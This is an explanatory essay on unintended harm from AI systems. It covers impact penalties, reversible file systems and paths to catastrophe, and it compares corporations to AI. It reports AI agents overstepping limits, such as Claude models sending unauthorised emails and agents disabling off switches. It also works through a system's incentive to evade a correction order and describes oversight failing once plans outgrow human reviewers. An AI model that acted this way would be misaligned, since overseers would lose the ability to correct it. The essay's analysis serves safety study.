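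Anthropic reports similar behaviour. Its Claude Opus 4.6 took risky actions without asking and in rare cases sent unauthorised emails to finish a task, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview names "reckless" actions as the main alignment concern for that model. The notes *Reckless Agentic Behavior* include under this term ignoring explicit or common-sense safety limits. Mythos Preview was the company's best-aligned model at the time but also posed the greatest alignment risk, because it could do more harm when it went wrong, its methods were harder to follow, and people had reason to supervise it less. Anthropic wrote that the later Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 still sometimes act recklessly or destructively in service of a user's goals.

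### Penalties for impact

Nobody can list every file an agent should spare or every object a robot should not knock over. Before 2025, several researchers therefore tried to penalise side effects in general. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward as

task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state).

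The *baseline* is the state of the world used for comparison, d measures how far the current state departs from it, and β sets how heavily that departure counts. With a suitable β, an agent will walk around a vase to avoid breaking it, because the detour barely reduces its reward. It will still break eggs to make an omelette, which a flat ban on irreversible actions would prevent, because the omelette is worth more than the penalty.

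One way to measure the departure is *relative reachability*, the average loss in the agent's ability to reach each possible state of the world:

d = (1 ÷ N) × sum over all N states of max(R(baseline, state) − R(current, state), 0).

In the simplest version, R is 1 if the agent can eventually get from the first state to the second, and 0 if it can't.

A *gridworld* is a toy environment made of squares. In a simple example with two rows of three squares, the top row holds the agent's starting square, a vase and the goal, in that order, and the bottom row is empty. The agent gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses one per move. Going straight through the vase takes two moves and scores 48, while going around it takes four and scores 46, so an agent with no penalty for side effects breaks the vase.

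This world has 11 states, because the agent can be in any of the five squares without the vase while the vase is whole, and in any of six once it is broken. All 11 are reachable at the start. Breaking the vase makes the five states with a whole vase permanently unreachable, so d = 5/11, or about 0.45. With β = 10, the direct route now scores about 43.5 and the detour still scores 46. Although nobody told the agent that vases matter, it takes the detour for any β above 4.4.

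A cruder measure penalises the agent only when it can no longer return to the baseline. The penalty reaches its maximum after any irreversible act, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking another hundred. Krakovna and colleagues showed the problem in a gridworld where a box blocks the agent's way. Pushing the box in either direction is irreversible, but one direction wedges it in a corner. The crude measure penalised both pushes equally, so the agent took the shorter path and wedged the box. With relative reachability, the agent pushed the box the other way.

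Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed *attainable utility preservation*, which measures changes in how well the agent could pursue other goals. The designer supplies some auxiliary goals. For each one, Q is the best total score the agent could still achieve on it after a given action. The agent's reward becomes

task reward − λ × (sum of |Q after acting − Q after doing nothing|) ÷ (sum of Q after doing nothing).

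Suppose three auxiliary goals are each worth 10 if the agent stands still. Walking into the vase reduces the first from 10 to 0, leaves the second unchanged and raises the third to 11, because the agent is now closer to something rewarded under that goal. The sizes of the changes add up to 11. Dividing by 30, the total value if the agent stands still, gives about 0.37, which the agent multiplies by λ.

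Turner and colleagues found that, surprisingly, the auxiliary goals could be random. In one gridworld, five were enough to limit side effects, and none had to resemble what the designers wanted. Their explanation is that destructive acts interfere with many goals at once. Breaking factory equipment, for instance, hinders anyone who wants to make something with it.

The formula counts gains as well as losses because an agent that disables its own off switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that. In one comparison by Krakovna and colleagues, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalized for both gains and losses did not. However, a penalty on all change also discourages improvements.

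### Choosing the baseline

A badly chosen baseline gives the agent a reason to do something perverse.

| Baseline | State for comparison | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | The agent prevents changes that others make |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | The agent undoes its own good work |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Harm that would also follow from doing nothing costs the agent nothing |

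Krakovna and colleagues illustrated the first problem with a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer who will eat it, an irreversible change. An agent that compared the world's current state with its starting state took the dish off the belt, though the dish had nothing to do with the agent's task. A water system with the same baseline might obstruct residents replacing their lead pipes.

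To show the second problem, they put a vase on the belt and rewarded the agent for rescuing it before it fell off the end. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so the penalty counted an intact vase as a departure from the baseline. With most versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected its reward, and then put the vase back to break.

The stepwise baseline avoided both problems in these tests. It penalizes each action once, when the agent takes it, so the agent gains nothing by reversing a rescue later. But a vase is still whole one step after the agent puts it on a conveyor belt, so to detect the later damage, the agent has to simulate what would happen with and without its action and compare the two futures. Doing nothing can also cause harm. If the driver of a car on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes and any coffee in it spills,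 so an agent at the wheel would receive no penalty for spilling the coffee. Comparing with a car that follows the road would fix this example, but no general rule identifies the sensible default for every task.

### Results in SafeLife

Gridworlds with a few dozen states are a weak test of whether an agent avoids side effects. Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley's *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) provides a harder test based on the Game of Life, in which simple rules make patterns of cells live, die and spread. An agent moves through the grid and earns points for building or removing certain patterns, but can easily destroy others nearby. Agents trained in the ordinary way scored well but caused large side effects.

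In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested attainable utility preservation in SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal. They created the goal by letting an agent move at random and training a network to compress its observations into one number. They measured side effects by how far the green patterns, which earned no points, ended up from where they would have been without the agent.

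| Task | Side effects, compared with an agent without the penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, many green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |

The penalty reduced the damage in all four tasks, usually with little loss of reward. A simpler penalty for any difference from the starting state prevented more side effects in some of the static tasks, but the agent earned less reward. When new cells kept appearing, the agent usually wandered around and earned nothing under the simpler penalty.

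The improvement from a single auxiliary goal is encouraging, but Turner and colleagues could not explain why four or eight worked worse. They also scored the agents in the training environments. When they raised the weight of the penalty far enough, the agents stopped moving.

### Effects missing from the model

All these penalties count only effects that the agent's model of the world represents. Suppose the model in the six-square world records the agent's position but not whether the vase is whole, so it has six states instead of 11. The agent can reach all six both before and after it breaks the vase, so d = 0 and it takes the direct route, however large β is. Attainable utility preservation fails in the same way, because no auxiliary goal defined on those six states can depend on the vase.

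The penalties can reduce accepted harm, since they give weight to foreseen effects that the objective leaves out. They do much less to reduce overlooked harm. A water system that models only pumps, prices and volumes would incur no penalty for lead in the water. Turner and colleagues mention the related problem that an agent may have distant effects that never show up in its auxiliary values.

A more detailed model would help, but it makes the calculation harder. Krakovna and colleagues computed reachability between all pairs of states and used a perfect simulator to predict the effects of inaction. A folder of 100 files, each present or deleted, already has about 10³⁰ states. Their formula also gives every state the same weight, so losing a temporary file counts as much as losing a contract. They suggest learning the weights from people, which partly brings back the problem of finding out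 what people care about.

### Safeguards for language-model agents

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the penalty to language-model agents. It replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from several reviewers, which can be weaker AI models, and penalises an action according to how far its scores differ from those of a cautious alternative. The weight of the penalty rises after each violation and falls while there are none. In two tests, this kept the rate of violations close to a target the researchers had set. Because the guarantee applies to a long-run average, it gives little assurance where a single violation would be a disaster.

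Other engineers make an agent's effects reversible instead of trying to predict them. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that sends an agent's changes to a separate layer and leaves the real files unchanged until the user approves. It also saves the state after each command as a *snapshot* the agent can return to, and gives the agent a list of what changed.

Tests of the YoloFS file system used 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly did damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. On an ordinary file system, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten of them. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight, without being told to look for it. In the other three, it saw the changes but took them for normal. One script copied a project's source code to another folder and then deleted the original, which the agent considered part of deploying the software.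 The user could still have rejected the changes.

This method has an advantage over impact penalties because it relies on a record of what happened rather than the agent's forecast, so it can reveal a deletion that the agent never considered. The three failures show that somebody still has to recognise the change as a harm. The test projects were only 10 to 41 lines long, so a deleted file stood out more than it would among thousands of routine changes.

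A more familiar precaution is a *sandbox*, which confines an agent to part of the computer. According to *The Agentic Blast Radius*, all the reported deletions by GPT-5.6 Sol happened without a sandbox. But a sandbox that lets an agent change the project it is working on does not protect that project, and 58% of the harm that Zhong and colleagues analysed stayed inside the project.

Snapshots and sandboxes don't help once an agent has legitimately sent an email or read out a password. The usual safeguard is for the agent to ask the user before taking such actions. Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues (2025) write in *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* that an agent that asks too little makes serious mistakes, while one that asks too much is no longer convenient. They suggest check-ins for high-stakes decisions.

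People who face hundreds of approval requests stop reading them. Automatic approval was a factor in 80 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, and in 31 the request gave too little information to judge, often because it showed a command but not what the command would do. YoloFS instead prompts the user about files, for example whether the agent may read a particular private key. On 112 routine tasks, it required an average of 0.4 user decisions per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone, and both completed nearly all the tasks.

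An agent could also decide when to ask. Suppose the user values the attention an interruption takes at $1, and a mistake would destroy $1,000 of work. Asking is worthwhile if the chance of a mistake is above 0.1%. But an agent that mistakes the user's home directory for temporary files will put that chance near zero and delete the directory without asking. A safer rule is to ask before every irreversible action, however confident the agent is. On a computer, the file system can enforce much of that rule. A system that runs a water supply would have to know which of its actions are irreversible. It could mistake a switch to river water for a reversible action if it didn't know that any resulting lead exposure can permanently harm children.

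## How an unintended harm could become a catastrophe

A catastrophe is harm on the scale of civilisation, whether or not humanity could recover from it. Most accidents do damage that can be repaired, and very few failures could cause a catastrophe by themselves.

Sienicki and Sienicki describe how a failure could become a catastrophe. Something goes wrong, the effects spread, people fail to stop them, and then people fail to recover. For example, if a system that manages a city's water puts lead in the taps, the harm spreads when other cities use the same system. People could not stop it if nobody tested the water in time, or if nobody remembered how to run the pumps by hand. Whether people can recover determines whether the damage is permanent. The permanent outcomes they consider are human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never rebuild, and a lasting loss of people's influence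 over their own future.

Past disasters have killed enormous numbers of people without ending civilisation, and evidence that a system would poison one city is not evidence that it would poison a thousand. The argument that harm would spread is strongest where services depend on one another. Telephone networks need electricity, and the crews who repair power lines need telephones, so a failure in either can prolong a failure in the other. Spare equipment and independent suppliers can break this cycle, provided they still work in the conditions that caused the first failure.

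Whether safeguards fail independently matters a great deal. Suppose that after a serious failure, containment, emergency response and recovery each fail one time in ten. If they fail independently, all three fail one time in a thousand. But if all three need the same communications network, and the original failure takes that network down one time in twenty, they fail together at least one time in twenty, or at least fifty times as often.

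### Why most accidents should stay small

An accident should be easier to contain than an attack, because a system that never wanted the harm has no reason to defend it. If the water system overlooked the lead pipes but cares about residents' health, it will switch back to the reservoir as soon as someone shows it the test results, whereas an attacker would hide them. People also learn from small accidents how to prevent large ones. Aviation, medicine and nuclear power have all developed standards and institutions for managing their hazards, and Sienicki and Sienicki accept this history as a substantial reason to be cautious about predicting catastrophe.

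The argument about resistance works well for overlooked and unforeseeable harm, and for erratic errors, where the system has no lasting goal to defend. It fails for accepted harm. A system that foresaw the lead and gave it no weight has no reason to preserve the lead, but it does have a reason to keep saving $10 million a year by using the river. Suppose the city orders it to switch back to the reservoir, and spending $1 million would give it a 50% chance of evading the order for a year. Its expected net gain from evasion is then 0.5 × $10 million − $1 million = $4 million.

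A trained system might not act on a theoretical incentive to evade correction, and might fail if it tried. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that designers could also choose an objective that scores accepting an authorised correction higher than evading it. A system with good values might still resist if it was sure that the people correcting it were wrong, so this protection depends partly on how well the system's confidence matches its accuracy.

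People can learn from an accident only if they notice that something went wrong and can still try again. Trial and error therefore fails if a safety method works up to some level of ability, then suddenly stops working and causes harm that nobody can reverse. Suppose engineers read and approve every plan the water system proposes. While they can follow the plans, their approval is good evidence of safety. Once the plans are too complicated for them, the system can win approval for plans that only look good, and years of successful approvals give no warning of the change.

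This can happen even if nobody deploys a system they believe is dangerous. Competition makes it more likely because it keeps making the tasks people give AI systems harder. For example, a political campaign that uses AI to win votes has a harder task once its opponent also uses AI.

Success at preventing small accidents can be a problem. The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, suggests that people may not pay for expensive precautions until they have had a clear warning. If they are good at catching small failures early, they may never have a medium-sized failure to warn them. Still, trial and error could keep working for a long time if abilities rise slowly and developers can use weaker systems they trust to check stronger ones.

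### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, trading programs helped cause a collapse in US share prices that the programs' owners had not intended. The fall erased $862 billion in 20 minutes, according to Bloomberg data quoted in ForexLive's *CFTC SEC panel issues report on May 6 flash crash* (2010).

A fund manager was using a program to sell *E-minis*, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* describes what regulators found. The program sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very quickly, absorbed the sales for nine minutes and then sold heavily for three. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. For the next minute and a half, the high-frequency traders passed contracts back and forth among themselves because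 too few other investors wanted to buy.

The program in effect used trading volume as a proxy for how much the market could absorb. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If traders then trade the same contracts among themselves until volume reaches 100,000 a minute, it sells 9,000, although no new buyer has appeared.

There were far too few buyers. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the fund sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 pm. All "fundamental" sellers together, a group that excludes high-frequency traders, sold about 80,000, while fundamental buyers bought only about 50,000. People also had trouble seeing what was happening. ForexLive reports that from 2:44, the New York Stock Exchange's public quotes for 1,665 securities were delayed by 5 to 20 seconds or more, while its private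 feeds were delayed by an average of 0.008 seconds.

An existing safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped the fall by automatically pausing E-mini trading for five seconds at 2:45:28. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned and prices began to recover, even though the fund's program went on selling until 2:51. Critch and Russell (2023) write in *TASRA* that humans were fortunately able to intervene afterward and reverse the damage. But the pause didn't require anyone to make a decision or understand the crash.

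People did learn from the accident. CNN Money's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that in June 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission approved a rule that stops trading in a stock for five minutes if its price moves 10% within five minutes. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after a major news event.

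The crash is good evidence that interacting programs can do enormous damage before people understand what is happening, but weaker evidence that such damage would last, because share prices are unusually easy to restore. The companies still had the same factories and customers after the crash, and investors outside the interacting programs still had money to buy shares. Some other harms would remain after a system was paused, such as lead that had already entered people's blood from a water supply.

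### Errors that nobody can undo

The 99.9% reliable system was likely to fail at least once in a thousand attempts, and much rarer errors add up in the same way. If each decision has a one-in-a-million chance of an irreversible error, the chance of at least one in a million independent decisions is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%.

A system that makes one decision a second reaches a million in less than 12 days. A thousand copies would together reach a million in about 17 minutes. To keep the chance of an irreversible error below 1% over those million decisions, the system would have to make such an error less than about once in a hundred million decisions.

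An irreversible error may be as minor as a lost photograph, and most decisions cannot do lasting damage at all. The calculation becomes frightening only if many decisions could each end in disaster. Operators can keep that number small, for example by letting a system design any number of chemical compounds but requiring separate approval before anyone makes one.

### Copies with the same flaw

The 63% figure depends on errors being independent, but systems that share a model, data or instructions can fail together without coordinating, as Sienicki and Sienicki note.

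In the earlier example of a thousand cities running copies of one water system, each copy might have a 1% chance of failing in a given year, either independently or because a rare condition triggers a shared flaw everywhere at once.

| | Independent failures | Shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures a year | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of at least one failure in a year | Over 99.99% | 1% |
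| Chance of more than 50 failures in a year | Practically zero | 1% |
| Chance of ten years without a failure | Practically zero | 90% |

A flaw shared by a thousand cities would do nothing for a century on average and then hit them all at once, so none could help another. People would also have no small accidents to learn from. After ten years without a failure, the system would look extremely safe.

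Independent failures can be more dangerous than shared ones. If one failure anywhere were enough to cause a catastrophe, independent copies would almost certainly cause one within the year, while copies that fail together would have only a 1% chance of doing so. A shared flaw is worse when the world can cope with a few failures but not with hundreds at once, as is probably true of water, electricity and food. Real systems fall between complete independence and always failing together, because cities that buy the same software still have different pipes and weather.

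Copies can also cause harm together when none of them is faulty. Critch and Russell give the example of a bot that persuades someone to spend a lunch break in Central Park. One person has a pleasant walk, but if a million copies persuade a million people, the park is overcrowded. They propose *scope sensitivity* as a remedy. Each copy would need a rough idea of how many others are running, and would usually act more cautiously the more there are.

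### Systems that people cannot afford to switch off

Switching off a dangerous system is often a good solution, especially when it runs on a few known machines. Sienicki and Sienicki explain that this may not be enough, even if the system doesn't resist, because people have to notice the danger in time, find everything that contributes to it, and stop it without causing something worse. If a city has dismissed the engineers who knew how to run the waterworks, switching off the system could leave residents with no water. The city would still have the legal right to switch it off, but doing so would cause more harm as old skills disappeared.

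Critch and Russell compare this kind of dependence to that of ants that feed on acacia trees, eventually lose the ability to digest other food, and end up protecting the trees. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano said that people who had made a collective system much more powerful than themselves would have no other options. He said they would eventually be unable to undo the change, because nearly everyone doing anything in the world, by which he meant mostly AI systems, would not want them to.

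Dependence also makes shared flaws more dangerous. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano says an unrecoverable breakdown would probably come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems would fail under the unusual conditions, and their failure would make conditions even stranger for the rest. Some of the systems in his scenario are also seeking power, so the breakdown is not purely an accident. But a cascade could begin without that motive, and it would be very hard to stop if people had kept no alternatives to the automated systems.

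Cities could reduce the danger by keeping trained staff and spare controls, and by practising with the AI system switched off. But these precautions cost money every year and seem useless until there is an emergency. A system told to cut the cost of water would probably find early on that it could save money by dropping them.

### Harm that no single system causes

Several AI systems can do harm together even if each does what its owner wants. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies a method from safety engineering that looks for hazards in the interactions between parts as well as in the parts themselves. The paper stresses that a hazard could arise even if every AI system involved worked exactly as its developers trained it to.

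Critch and Russell's taxonomy sorts harms to society by whose actions led to them, whether those people were unified, and whether they acted deliberately. Four of its six types can occur without anyone wanting the harm; the other two involve deliberate use of AI as a weapon. In one of the four, *diffusion of responsibility*, nobody in particular is responsible for the process that causes the harm, as in the flash crash.

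A *bigger than expected* harm happens when a technology has far more influence than its creators planned. For example, an advice bot does well in tests on individuals, and then more than half of people in their twenties start using it. It often suggests getting some distance from sources of stress. Whole groups of friends hear the same advice, encourage each other, and leave their jobs or colleges.

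A *worse than expected* harm comes from a product that its makers meant to have a large effect. In one story, an email assistant learns from how often people send its drafts. Users send more of them when they feel nervous, so the assistant learns to warn them that others might take offence, and over the years people come to distrust each other. In *wilful indifference*, a company has reason to suspect such a problem but keeps a profitable product unchanged. This resembles accepted harm, except that the people in charge are the ones who accept it.

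Critch and Russell illustrate diffusion of responsibility on a larger scale with a story about a *production web*. Companies hand management over to software because automated rivals are faster and cheaper. Automated firms in materials, construction, freight and manufacturing increasingly trade with one another, until together they can operate without any human work. Living standards rise at first. By the time people agree that these companies are using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, people depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot easily shut them down. Critch and Russell give no probability for the story, but it describes how a catastrophe could happen without any single decision looking reckless.

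The first part of Christiano's *What failure looks like* suggests why people might not notice in time. Machine learning is especially good at achieving goals that people can measure over short periods. Police who want fewer reported crimes can prevent crime or discourage people from reporting it, and AI will make both easier. For a while, people will spot such tricks and improve the measures. As the world becomes more complicated, they will need AI to do this too, and they will have to judge that AI by something measurable. Many people will really be getting richer, so even well-informed observers may disagree about whether anything is wrong. In the three-goods example, this would be like seeing the first two goods increase but being unable to see the third.

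In the discussion of the post, Carl Shulman doubted that such a halfway state could last. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo the manipulation, while people who had lost the power to do so would soon lose nearly all control. Christiano agreed that the period might be brief, but thought it mattered because it would include the last chances to prevent the worse outcome. His median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

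### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their economies, cultures and governments without any sudden failure. These institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the institutions cannot function without human work. The need for human work is easy to overlook because it has always been there. A government funded by its citizens' taxes needs those citizens to be productive and cooperative. If it were funded by taxes on AI profits instead, it would have less reason to listen to its citizens, as is often the case for governments with large oil revenues.

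Attempts to correct one institution can weaken people's influence over another. If the state supports everyone who has lost work to AI, it gains economic power over them at the same time as they lose their economic power over it. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on lobbying against limits on the practice. Countries that restrict AI to protect their citizens may fall behind countries that don't.

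In the milder outcome, people live comfortably but no longer direct the economy. In the severe one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP and of major business decisions, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and taxing AI revenue. They expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because companies gain more from getting around the rules as the forbidden uses become more valuable.

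The process could also end abruptly. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and non-linear: many small disruptions weaken society until a critical event sets off a catastrophe. If that is right, gradual loss of control would make each step from accident to catastrophe more likely.

A main objection is that people would fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that scenarios of gradual decline include the feedback that worsens the decline but leave out the feedback that would slow it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Unions in the creative industries have recently gone on strike for rules on AI. Many of the workers whom AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better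 able to organise than earlier workers. The United States, the European Union and China also have very different institutions, so the same decline is unlikely to happen everywhere at once.

This is a strong objection to the idea that disempowerment is inevitable, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and expects that conflict over AI could be highly disruptive. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI could enable a state to predict and prevent unrest. A strike puts pressure on employers only while they need the strikers. People would therefore have the best chance of changing course while they still do much of the work, but most of them might be getting richer then and see little reason to try.

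## Corporations described as slow artificial intelligence

In Critch and Russell's story of the production web, automated companies use up the resources people need to live. Some writers think ordinary companies, staffed entirely by people, already behave like badly designed AI systems. They call corporations *slow AI*, meaning artificial goal-seekers that run at human speed. The comparison is older than the name, and people have used it to argue for very different things.

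### Who made the comparison, and why

The mathematician Norbert Wiener made an early version of the comparison in his 1950 book *The Human Use of Human Beings*. He warned that a decision-making machine that cannot learn will carry out its instructions literally, like the talisman in W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw". In the story, a father wishes for money and receives it as compensation for his son's death at work. Wiener extended the warning to "machines of flesh and blood", meaning armies, laboratories, government bureaus and corporations that use people as parts. He argued that people have to ask either kind of machine the right question and stay responsible for what they asked.

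In *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk he gave in Leipzig in December 2017, the science fiction writer Charles Stross described corporations as "very old, very slow" AIs. He was responding to Elon Musk's fear of a *paperclip maximiser*, a hypothetical AI system that turns everything it can reach into paperclips because it has no other goal. According to Stross, companies have official goals, such as making cars or beer, but all share the implicit goal of bringing in revenue, because a company without revenue goes bust or a bigger one takes it over. He thought the long history of companies was a good guide to how new kinds of AI would behave, and that the laws meant to control companies were already too slow.

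*Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, an essay the novelist Ted Chiang wrote for BuzzFeed the same month, starts from another of Musk's examples, an AI system that covers the whole planet with strawberry fields because its task is to pick strawberries. Chiang used to wonder how such a clever system could fail to question whether this was a good idea. Then he realised that corporations also lack the ability to question what they are doing, which he calls *insight*. The people in charge presumably have it, but capitalism doesn't reward them for using it. Chiang thinks the fear of superintelligence mainly shows that technologists cannot imagine anything powerful behaving better than their own companies. He would rather see governments regulate those companies.

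Stuart Russell took the danger from AI more seriously and used corporations as evidence for it. In *Human Compatible* (2019) he criticised what he calls the *standard model* of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and it works out how to achieve it. His summary of the argument, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, says that economists who maximise corporate profit work in the same way, and it credits the computer scientist Danny Hillis with the analogy between uncontrollable AI and fossil fuel companies. In a Financial Times column reprinted by the NZ Herald, Russell said the fossil fuel industry was like an AI system with the fixed objective of maximising profit, and that "it has won". He sees little sense in blaming companies, because "we're the ones who wrote the rules" (*Stuart Russell's 2021 Reith Lectures on 'Living with Artificial Intelligence'*). He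 proposes building AI systems that are unsure what people want and keep learning it from what people do.

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi drew almost the opposite lesson. A popular internet joke depicts language models as shoggoths, the shapeless servants that rebel against their masters in a horror novel by H. P. Lovecraft. Farrell and Shalizi (2023), in *Behold the AI shoggoth*, replied that people have lived among such monsters for centuries, in the form of markets, bureaucracies and electoral democracy. Shalizi's *On Shoggothim* (2023) adds corporations to the list. Like language models, all of these condense more knowledge than any person could hold into a form people can use. Farrell (2023), in *Shoggoths amongst us*, a longer version of the first essay, says that none of these systems is intelligent or able to make choices on its own behalf.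 He hopes that people who understand this will stop worrying about machines taking over and study how the new systems change the old ones. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies*, also applies the term "slow-AI" to markets, bureaucracies and democracies.

These writers disagree about what a corporation is. Stross's and Russell's comparisons depend on corporations pursuing goals. Shalizi, in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), said that markets and bureaucracies have a "drive" to expand, but considered even the word "purpose" too human for them.

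### How a corporation searches for profit

In *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures* (2012), the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers argues that corporations fit a standard textbook definition of an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. A company's sensors could be its sales figures and customer complaints. It acts by signing contracts, buying property, hiring people and going to court. Some of its knowledge is in documents and databases, but Kuipers thinks most of it is in the minds and skills of its staff.

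A company chooses its actions through a procedure. Kuipers describes one person making a decision and others checking it against the company's goals before anyone acts on it. A chemical company that needs a new plant, for example, may have its engineers propose five designs, its accountants estimate the return on each, and its board pick the best. In this case the company is an optimiser in the ordinary sense.

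According to *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026), the philosopher Peter French argued in 1979 that a corporation has what he called an *internal decision structure*. This consists of an organisation chart and rules for making decisions, and it combines the intentions and acts of individuals into a decision of the corporation. Kuipers cites Apple pushing out its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985 as evidence that such a decision can differ from any one person's wishes. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) stresses that people can ultimately trace a corporation's decisions back to human agents and shareholders. Both descriptions can be true, because a person signs every contract but often chooses from options that the company's procedures have already ranked.

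The ranking depends on the company's accounts, which record what customers pay minus the company's costs, including wages, materials, taxes and fines. An illness among the neighbours appears in the accounts only if it costs the company something, such as court-awarded damages. Profit, the difference between income and costs, is a better candidate for a company's objective than revenue, which Stross used in his talk, since a shop that sold $20 notes for $19 would have enormous revenue until it went bankrupt. If the company's shares trade on a stock exchange, managers also watch the share price, which depends largely on the profits investors expect.

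Competition and investment act as a second search, this time among companies. Suppose two companies start with equal capital and reinvest everything they earn, but one grows by 10% a year and the other by 5%. After 30 years the first has about 17.4 times its original capital and the second about 4.3 times, so the faster-growing company owns 80% of their combined capital. This would happen even if neither company's managers were trying to maximise profit and the first just happened to have more profitable habits. Investors speed this up by selling shares in less profitable companies, replacing directors, or selling the company to a buyer who expects to earn more from it.

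Kuipers compares this to Darwinian evolution and expects the survivors to be good at accumulating and protecting wealth. Stross says that the lifespan of a typical company in the S&P 500 share index fell from 60 years in the 1950s to less than 20 by 2017, mainly because companies buy one another. That is weaker evidence of selection for profit than it sounds, because a company that is doing very well can also disappear in a takeover, with its shareholders receiving a high price.

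### What profit leaves out

Profit is often a good proxy for public benefit. If customers willingly pay more for a product than it costs to make, the company has probably turned its materials and labour into something people value more. Farrell describes how prices make this possible without anyone understanding the whole economy. A company that makes car batteries doesn't need to know how miners extract lithium, only what lithium costs.

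But prices leave out some costs. Suppose each batch of paint a factory makes leaves a barrel of toxic waste. Customers pay $100 for a batch that is worth $120 to them. A batch costs $80 to make if the factory treats the waste. Dumping the barrel in a river saves the factory $10 and costs the people downstream $50.

| Dollars per batch | Factory treats the waste | Factory dumps it | Factory dumps it and pays a $50 tax |
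|---|---|---|---|
| Company's profit | 20 | 30 | -20 |
| Customers' gain | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Neighbours' loss | 0 | -50 | -50 |
| Tax revenue | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Total benefit | 40 | 0 | 0 |

Without a tax, dumping waste in the river raises the company's profit from $20 to $30 and reduces the total benefit from $40 to $0. The $50 of harm to others is an externality. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the clean river would be an attribute that the proxy omits. The managers may know exactly what the waste does, in which case this is accepted harm.

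Kinder managers might treat the waste anyway, but competition limits how long they can afford to. A rival that dumps its waste can lower its price to $75 and still earn $5 a batch, while the careful company would lose $5 a batch at that price. Unless the careful company has some other advantage, such as customers who will pay extra for clean production, it has to start dumping or go out of business.

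A tax of $50 on each dumped barrel adds the missing cost to the company's accounts. Dumping now loses the company $20 a batch, while treating the waste still earns it $20. The company therefore treats the waste, which keeps the neighbours safe and avoids the tax. Its managers don't have to care about the river, and the rival faces the same tax. Economists call this a *Pigouvian tax*, after Arthur Pigou, and a carbon tax applies the same idea to greenhouse gases.

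Any tax above $10 would have changed this factory's choice, but it should be set at $50 because other factories have different costs. A factory that could treat its waste for $30 a barrel would keep dumping under a $15 tax, even though treatment would cost less than the harm. A factory that could treat its waste only for $70 a barrel would dump it and pay the $50 tax. Dumping would waste less than treatment in that case, but the factory's neighbours would still suffer unless they received the money.

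For the tax to work, someone also has to know that each barrel does $50 of harm and be able to count the barrels. If inspectors find and tax only one dumped barrel in ten, the average tax is $5 a barrel and dumping is profitable again. The number of barrels found then becomes a proxy for the harm, and the company can lower it by dumping at night, much as the city's system could flush the pipes behind the test taps.

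### Whether a corporation has one objective

The paint factory example assumes that the company maximises profit. Many people believe that the law requires real companies to do the same. The usual authority is *Dodge v. Ford*, a 1919 case in which the Michigan Supreme Court said that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders". In 2010, a Delaware court also ruled against the founders of the advertising website Craigslist, who had protected the company's culture at the expense of its shareholder eBay. The court held that directors who choose to run a for-profit company must promote its value for stockholders.

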